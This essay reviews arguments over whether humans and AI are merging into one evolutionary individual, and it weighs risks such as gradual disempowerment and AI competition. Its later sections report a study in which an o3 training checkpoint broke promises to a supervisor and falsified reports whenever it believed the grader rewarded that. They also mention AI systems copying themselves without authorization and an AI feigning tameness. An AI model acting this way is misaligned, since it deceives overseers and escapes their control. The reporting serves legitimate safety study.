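In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey treats AI as something that arose inside the human lineage, unlike the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. He calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces a new component and then makes it part of what parents pass to offspring. His closest biological precedent for the start of this process is transmissible cancer. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumor cells have escaped the body that produced them and now spread from animal to animal as lineages of their own. They show that a new evolving population can come from within an organism, although these lineages became parasites. He then describes three routes by which humans and AI might form a composite.

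Some AI systems persist without reproducing. Developers retrain and update them, and each version keeps much of what the last one learned. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which changes acquired during life are passed on. He places current large language models broadly in this group. They can change which human traits succeed, but they do not produce lineages of human–AI composites. Even if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, he would call it a boundary case, because only the humans would be reproducing.

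Companies run thousands of copies of language models, and developers build new versions from old ones, so one could reasonably say that models reproduce and treat a family of them as a lineage. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Today's commercial models are closer to the breeder scenario. But this affects only whether AI has descendants. When a company copies a model, it does not copy the people who use it, so copying does not create a new human–AI composite.

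In one scenario, AI systems would vary, reproduce and evolve on their own before becoming tied to people, much like the egalitarian transition that produced the complex cell. Each side could evolve in ways that harmed the other, so Rainey expects a stable partnership to need some way to punish cheating or choose better partners.

Biologists and philosophers disagree about how near such lineages are. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled AI evolution would be dangerous but thinks that Müller and his co-authors overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and without authorization, by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They agree that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Their evidence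 makes it harder to dismiss replicating AI as remote. It has little bearing on a merger, though, because a program copies itself onto another machine without a human partner, and its success doesn't depend on whether any particular person has children.

Rainey considers AI passed from parent to child the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. It would not require changes to human DNA. In his 2023 example, society requires everyone to carry an AI device, and each child's device receives algorithms copied from the parents' devices. If families with some combinations of human and AI traits had more children than others, and the children inherited both kinds of traits, natural selection could act on the combination. Parents already pass on devices, subscriptions and settings, which Rainey counts as elements of such a system.

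The speed of AI change is a serious obstacle. A human generation takes decades, while a new model can reach millions of families in a day and make their assistants more alike. Any AI trait a child inherited would have to survive many such updates and still affect how many children they later had. Human culture in general has a similar problem. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, reports the philosopher Kim Sterelny's argument that people learn from many members of their community, so a cultural trait often has no clear parent. Rainey's imagined law would avoid this by specifying where each child's AI must come from, but no society has such a law.

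Rainey has become more cautious about the likelihood of a transition between humans and AI. In 2023 he called egalitarian transitions between humans and AI devices likely and thought they might begin unintentionally. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) describes his newer paper as setting out the conditions for a transition without predicting one.

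### Businesses that copy themselves

Rainey's example of a business seems closer to present conditions than the inherited device. Companies vary and compete, but they seldom produce offspring that resemble them, partly because much of what makes a company work is in its employees' heads. Suppose a company puts its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions into an AI system. Its owners could then install a copy elsewhere and let it recruit and train new people. If the new business resembled the old one and could be copied in turn, the market would favor the business–AI composites that produced the most successful copies.

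Rainey thanks Thore Schönfeldt for ideas about how business structures might support this kind of evolution. Schönfeldt proposes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that humans and AI could make the transition through such organizations.

Unlike the global system, the example has many separate composites, each with a parent. Franchises already copy themselves to some extent through manuals and training courses, and AI could make the copies much more faithful. But the new business would recruit its humans rather than produce them. They could quit, work for a competitor, and have children who never joined the company. Selection might then shape organizations, and even which kinds of workers they hire, while humans continued to reproduce biologically outside them. The business could become a kind of evolutionary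 individual, but its workers would remain much less bound to it than mitochondria are to a cell.

### The test applied to three cases

Agüera y Arcas accepts Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's three features as the marks of a major transition, so it is fair to test his examples against them.

| Feature | Complex cell | Electrified city | People using language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that once replicated alone now replicate only as a whole | Yes | No | No |
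| Division of labor makes the whole more efficient | Yes | Yes, in work but not in reproduction | Unclear |
| New ways of storing and transmitting information support the whole | Yes | Yes, but not from parent city to offspring city | Yes, but not from parent composite to offspring composite |

The complex cell has all three: its parts reproduce only together, do different work and rely on genes kept mostly in the nucleus.

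An electrified city clearly divides labor, and it stores and sends information in ways that no village could, but it does not meet the criterion of reproduction. Its residents can move away and raise children elsewhere, and its generators never replicated at all. Cities also do not regularly produce daughter cities that inherit their character. Agüera y Arcas's point that New Yorkers cannot survive alone does not address reproduction. Nejad Kourki accepts that people have become less and less able to live apart from society, but notes that societies can become dependent on their own parts in this way without becoming able to reproduce.

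The biologist Daniel McShea, whose objections Nejad Kourki sets out, adds two differences that apply well to cities. People belong to families, firms and nations that cut across one another, whereas a cell belongs to one body. People's specialization is also mostly behavioral and reversible, so an electrician can retrain as a nurse, while a neuron in a human brain does not become a muscle cell.

People who use language models meet the information feature most easily. A model compresses a vast amount of human writing into a form that can answer questions, which no library could do. But millions of people use the same model, so it does not pass one human–AI pair's traits on to that pair's descendants.

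The division of labor is harder to judge. Many people give models some of their writing, programming or research and do the rest themselves, but which tasks they hand over keeps changing. Agüera y Arcas expects AI to become capable of any kind of information work and thinks jobs involving human touch or presence will be the safest. If so, humans and AI might settle into different roles, with people valued for their physical presence. But an AI that can do most of its human partner's work could also replace that partner, and we can't predict from the three features which will happen.

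Humans and AI most clearly fall short of being one evolutionary individual because they reproduce separately. People have children without AI, and developers copy models without any children being born. A defender could object that the complex cell would also have failed this test early on, when the bacterium inside it could still leave and live alone. That is a good reason not to treat the present result as final. Stronger evidence would be human–AI composites that are starting to produce others like themselves. Agüera y Arcas points to growing dependence and a growing number of AI systems, but both could continue for a long time without that happening.

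### A looser standard for culture

The best reply for Agüera y Arcas is that this standard comes from bodies and cells, and culture works differently. Ideas spread between strangers and improve within a lifetime, so it would be surprising if a cultural transition needed parents and offspring. The original list of major transitions supports him, since it includes both the genetic code and human language. Szathmáry still uses the term "major transition" broadly. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he has warned of one in which evolving AI replaces or dominates humans, which would not be a merger.

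Several researchers have tried to keep the idea of an individual while loosening what counts as one. The ecologist Yohay Carmel judges societies by size, specialization and whether their members can live apart. He finds six transitions, from the first farming settlements to, more tentatively, a single global network. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod look for the new unit in groups of traditions, such as all the skills needed to hunt large animals. Nejad Kourki objects that traditions are more like the traits of an individual than like individuals. He would still allow calling some cultural changes major transitions in a broad sense, as long as nobody assumes they work as the biological ones did.

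On that broad reading, AI may well qualify, and Agüera y Arcas could keep much of his history. But he would have to give up the first of his three features and much of his explanation. Nejad Kourki, following McShea, distinguishes selection among things that reproduce from selection among things that only grow or last. Reproduction creates many varied offspring, so selection can build complex adaptations over generations. Growth is much less effective at this. A large tree, for example, is not fitter just because it has more cells. The population booms that Agüera y Arcas credits to steam and electricity are growth of this kind. They show that the partnerships were productive, but not that selection was fitting people and machines together into a better whole.

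The looser standard also weakens his claim that transitions are coming faster. He attributes the acceleration to better learners reaching the next transition sooner, and he told Bratton that each merger leaves more parts available to combine. But his list includes farming, cities, steam, electricity and AI, all from the last ten thousand years or so, partly because he holds them to a looser standard than the complex cell. If he applied that looser standard to the distant past, he might also have to count many old partnerships between species, making the acceleration less dramatic.

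Agüera y Arcas could restate his claim as one about intelligence, since he already describes humanity as collectively superintelligent. People and AI might think together as a group without reproducing as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats shared thinking and shared reproduction as separate questions and asks what further organization an evolving human–AI composite would need to count as a cognitive individual. A claim about shared thinking would fit Agüera y Arcas's evidence better, but he could then infer much less from the history of the mitochondrion about where the partnership is going.

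The same limit would apply to his critics' predictions. Carmel predicts that as societies become individuals, they will control their members more tightly, and Rainey similarly expects the parts of any new individual to lose autonomy. Nejad Kourki responds by citing David Graeber and David Wengrow, who describe early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine that grew complex without the same degree of control from above. If humans and AI are not becoming one reproducing whole, the cell's success and the mitochondrion's loss of independence are both unreliable guides to what will happen to people.

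## Would a merger with AI be good for humans?

People could gain or lose a great deal from AI without ever forming one evolutionary individual with it. In the chapter that Antikythera put online, Agüera y Arcas is hopeful about the outcome, though he expects difficulties along the way. Much of his hope rests on biology. He thinks people who fear AI have misunderstood how species relate to one another and what intelligence is.

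### Harm without a pecking order

Agüera y Arcas traces much of the fear to dominance hierarchy, a ranking among animals of one species that settles who gives way to whom. In a troop of monkeys, the ranking prevents constant fights over food and mates because each animal knows in advance who would win. He argues that such a ranking makes little sense between species, and that AI systems have no reason to compete for rank because they have no use for people's food or partners. He also thinks the human wish to stay dominant explains why companies have made their chatbots so servile.

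Agüera y Arcas concedes that AI, unlike wheat, money and cats, can model every side of human behavior. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, could act jealous and possessive when prompted. He considers the ability to model such behavior useful, because AI has to understand people to work with them, but he doesn't want AI to behave that way itself, especially once it can do more than chat.

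However, one species can ruin another without outranking it, as Agüera y Arcas accepted in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay he wrote with Richards and other colleagues for the magazine *Noema*. The essay lists three ways in which one species has driven another extinct: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the climate or habitat. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species. The essay uses this case to show that a less intelligent species can wipe out more intelligent ones. The case also shows that destruction on this scale doesn't require a wish to dominate.

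According to the essay, none of the three applies to current AI, because people supply its energy and chips, it cannot hunt people, and people determine its effect on the climate. The strength of this argument depends on how much control people have over those things.

Power can also be useful to an agent that has no instinct for status. Whatever its goal, an agent is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources. AI researchers call this argument instrumental convergence, and Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, distinguish it from arguments based on evolution. Because the argument does not depend on AI systems being like apes, Agüera y Arcas needs a separate reply to it, and he denies that intelligent agents pursue goals so single-mindedly.

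### What became of the partners in earlier mergers

Earlier forms of life have often survived major transitions. Bacteria still live alongside complex cells, asexual organisms alongside sexual ones, and solitary insects alongside colonies. Agüera y Arcas mentions this in support of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, but it is also reassuring, because it means a new level of organization need not replace the old one.

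The bacterial lineage that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and cannot live alone. Only the bacteria that stayed out of the merger kept their independence. Their closest human match would be people like the Pirahã, and very few others could now live as the Pirahã do.

Rainey warns in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, a subordinate supplier of energy. In evolutionary theory, the lineage that starts a transition does not necessarily end up in charge. Selection on a human–AI composite would favor control by whichever part was better at coordinating the whole, even though humans had created the AI.

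This warning applies in full only if humans and AI come to reproduce as a unit, which they do not do now. A milder version could apply under much weaker conditions. Rainey gives the example of businesses that copy themselves with the help of AI, and he expects these companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines and decisions. These workers could still quit, but they would have little say over their work.

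Agüera y Arcas's example of wheat gives some support to this worry. He asks whether farmers domesticated wheat or wheat domesticated farmers, and cites the anthropologist James C. Scott's book *Against the Grain*, which describes how badly farming damaged people's health, freedom and wellbeing. Agüera y Arcas adds that most people escaped serfdom and misery only in the last century or two. Farming allowed far more people to live, but he doesn't accept numbers as a measure of success, since nobody considers battery chickens successful just because there are so many of them.

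He concludes that it is a mistake to ask which partner is the boss. He may be right, but we can still ask whether early farmers were sicker and less free than the foragers before them. If Scott is right that they were, a merger can succeed for thousands of years while most of the people in it are worse off.

The Industrial Revolution followed a similar course on a shorter timescale. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s to protect their livelihoods, lost to the factory owners, and the next few generations of workers endured terrible conditions in factories and mines. Agüera y Arcas stresses that people today mostly live longer, richer and easier lives; global life expectancy at birth was only 32 in 1900. He blames the suffering on human choices and thinks that rules could prevent much of it this time, though he admits that countries find it hard to agree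 on how not to compete. This is a reasonable argument for optimism about the long run, but a weaker one for optimism about the lives of people in the first century of a transition.

Agüera y Arcas does not claim that nature is always cooperative. He describes the jungle as a network of mutual aid that includes predation and parasitism, and he notes that sudden changes have occasionally caused mass die-offs across the planet.

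He also warns that dependence makes people vulnerable. A nuclear weapon detonated in space above the United States could destroy most of the country's electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The Pirahã would not be affected, but he expects mass death would quickly follow wherever people rely on electronics. If people come to rely on AI as they rely on electricity, its failure could be just as dangerous, even if the AI had always served them well.

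### How long AI will need people

Agüera y Arcas argues that AI depends on people, farming and human culture even more than people do. Richards and colleagues compare humans to the plants that produce our oxygen. They think a superintelligent AI would recognize that it needs humanity and try to preserve it, so mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, is much more likely than competition. The comparison offers limited comfort, because people need plants but have still cleared a great deal of forest and decide which plants to keep and how many.

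The essay concedes that the dependence could end. If machines ran all the mines, ships, power plants, chip factories and data centers, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were unnecessary. In 2023 its authors thought that level of automation was a long way off, because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. They also expected that people could intervene at each major step toward full automation.

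Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control well before that, without any AI deciding to harm them. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. What people buy with their wages steers what the economy produces. If AI replaces their work, most of that money will go elsewhere. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages will also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

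This is a serious problem for checkpoints, which help only if people still have the power to act when they reach one. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make each later step harder to stop. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that do not.

Agüera y Arcas recognizes much of the economic danger. He retells a thought experiment by the futurist Martin Ford in which aliens arrive and are happy to work for nothing. Businesses and countries that refuse their labor lose to those that accept it, and eventually so many people are unemployed that nobody can buy what the aliens make. Ford proposes a universal basic income, and Agüera y Arcas takes the idea seriously. He doesn't know what economic system would suit a world full of AI, but he thinks institutions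 change slowly enough to leave time to work one out.

A basic income would prevent poverty, but it would not restore the influence people had as workers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off while AI makes more and more of the decisions about what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

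Agüera y Arcas's forecast gives another reason to doubt that AI will keep needing people. He expects the human population to peak this century and then fall, mainly because children in rich economies cost their parents money instead of earning it. He expects the number of AIs to grow far faster than the human population did in any baby boom, though he admits that AIs are hard to count because people can copy a model or run it only briefly. He welcomes a smaller human population because it would let damaged ecosystems recover. But he also notes that people in advanced economies now consume more than they produce. Fewer people could still live very well, but by his account the economy would rely on them less.

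Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes people lose more control and leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the trend. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. How people interpret AI can change what they do about it, and they may organize against it long before they lose control.

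This makes it less likely that humans will lose power without conflict, but the outcome could still be dangerous, since Jedlička expects that AI could cause major social conflict. Resistance can also fail, as it did for the Luddites. Twentieth-century unions did better, but their strikes worked because employers needed the strikers, and AI could end that need.

### Does intelligence maximize anything?

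In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom told the best-known story of an AI catastrophe. Someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. It builds factories, outwits anyone who tries to stop it, and eventually turns the whole Earth into paperclips. Agüera y Arcas agrees that a machine like this would be disastrous whatever it was maximizing, but he denies that intelligence works this way.

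His argument starts from the assumption that one number, V, sums up everything an agent values, and that the agent always chooses the option with the higher V. If it prefers B to A and C to B, then

V(A) < V(B) < V(C)

and it must prefer C to A. An agent that preferred A to C would be going around in a loop, which is impossible if every step raises V. The same holds for an agent that moves continuously and always heads straight uphill. Its direction is then the gradient of V, and a gradient has no rotation:

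∇ × (∇V) = 0

Agüera y Arcas compares this kind of loop to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs all the way around and ends where it began.

People do choose in loops, though. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people gambles with prizes between $4 and $5, where the chance of winning fell slightly faster than the prize rose. People generally took the bigger prize when two gambles were similar, but the better odds when choosing between the two extremes. Tversky compared them to a customer who adds one accessory after another to a $2,089 car, finds that the price has reached $2,593, and then prefers the plain model.

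Agüera y Arcas concludes that no evolved creature maximizes a single value. An ant has to avoid starving, freezing, drying out and being eaten, but within those limits evolution does little to determine its behavior.

Tversky's results show that no fixed ranking of the gambles can explain those choices, but Agüera y Arcas's everyday examples are weaker. He notes that food is good only until one is full, but a single score could take hunger into account. He replies that a score that keeps changing to fit whatever the agent does explains nothing. That is true, but "food is worth more to the hungry" is a stable rule. More importantly, an inconsistent agent can still be dangerous. Humans have circular preferences, and they have still driven many species extinct.

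The argument also has little bearing on machines, because evolution did not produce them. In 2024, Agüera y Arcas attributed general intelligence to training models to predict, rather than training them to score highly on particular tasks. But prediction training also minimizes a single number, the model's error. The resulting models can discuss almost anything, yet they show no sign of trying to reduce that error. So training on a score doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues the score, though experiments are needed to find out whether it sometimes does.

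### Evidence from reinforcement learning

AI companies have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automated program, scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this teaches models to aim for high scores. Ordinary tests cannot easily show this, because if the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that aims to do what they want.

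The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, and users or OpenAI leaders who preferred the opposite. For another copy, the documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers measured the grader's influence as

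Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often a model used the style when it believed the grader wanted it and the other party did not. R₂ is how often it used the style when it believed the reverse. A positive Δ means the grader had more influence. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, Δ rose during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders.

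The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
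|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a high score. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The model had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The late version was also not a paperclip maximizer. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks reward only in some situations, or as a means to something else. But their results show that training on a score can make a model put the score ahead of its developers' wishes, and that this tendency can grow as training continues. Agüera y Arcas's argument about living things does not rule this out.

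### Bred or wild?

Competition between AI systems might also make them selfish, even if no developer wanted it. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks bases this argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them and developers copy and build on the successful ones. Natural selection usually favors organisms that put themselves first, so Hendrycks expects it to favor AI systems that seek power and resist being shut down. Agüera y Arcas concludes nearly the opposite, that evolution rewards cooperation.

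Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument shifts between two meanings of natural selection. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders did not let aggressive animals reproduce. Selection usually produces selfishness only when it is blind. So far, people decide which AI systems to copy, which makes AI more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. Developers also redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from rivals, whereas natural selection works best on small changes passed from parent to offspring.

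Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since some breeders want fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, could be gravely dangerous.

A clever AI might only pretend to be tame, but Boudry and Friederich reply that it would need to be selfish already to have a reason to pretend, so pretending cannot explain where the selfishness came from. The experiment on o3 suggests a simpler way for developers to be fooled. The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have thought it trustworthy and kept it. Ordinary training produced this behavior, without generations of increasingly selfish ancestors.

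Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could be dangerous for reasons other than natural selection, so the experiment does not refute them. But it suggests that controlling which AI systems get copied is a weaker safeguard than controlling which dogs breed. A dog cannot work out what the breeder is looking for, but an AI may be able to because, as Agüera y Arcas concedes, it can model people.

### Alignment and the ranking of risks

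Alignment is AI researchers' term for making an AI's values consistent with human ones. Agüera y Arcas doubts that fixed rules can achieve this, because applying a rule sensibly already takes judgment. He also rejects Bostrom's suggestion of giving a superintelligent AI one clearly defined top goal, because he thinks this would invite the disasters Bostrom fears.

His alternative is diversity. He describes intelligence as an ecology of different agents that model one another, and he argues that it becomes less intelligent as it becomes more uniform. Filling the universe with copies of anything, whether paperclips or simulated people, would therefore be a failure of intelligence. This ideal is appealing, but it doesn't tell a developer how to make a given model keep its promises. Diversity also doesn't guarantee a place for any one species, since life on Earth has stayed diverse while most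 species that ever lived have died out.

Agüera y Arcas seems to accept this. He thinks there will probably still be humans in ten thousand years, "if we don't mess up", but no recognizable ones in ten million. He argues that if life and intelligence tend to spread, many kinds of intelligence should eventually populate the universe, even in the unlikely event that all of them descend from life on Earth. Someone who welcomes that prospect could call the merger a success even if humans eventually disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people will keep control of their own future, so they disagree with him partly about what would count as a good outcome.

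He ranks hostile superintelligence well below nuclear war and climate change as a threat, though above an asteroid impact. More than a thousand Russian warheads are ready to launch, and a single mistake could start a nuclear war tomorrow. Climate change is already happening, and nobody knows how bad it will get.

Richards and colleagues add that attention and money are limited, so making extinction by AI a global priority would take both away from present harms such as surveillance and manipulation. They compare the argument for this priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs every other concern, however unlikely the loss is. The comparison is a good reply to people who rely only on the size of the stakes, but not to people who think extinction by AI is fairly likely.

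The ranking also leaves out some of what his critics fear. Agüera y Arcas puts AI's effects on democracy, civil liberties and the economy in a separate group of important, even urgent, problems. Kulveit and colleagues think those effects could permanently disempower humanity, even if no AI turns hostile.
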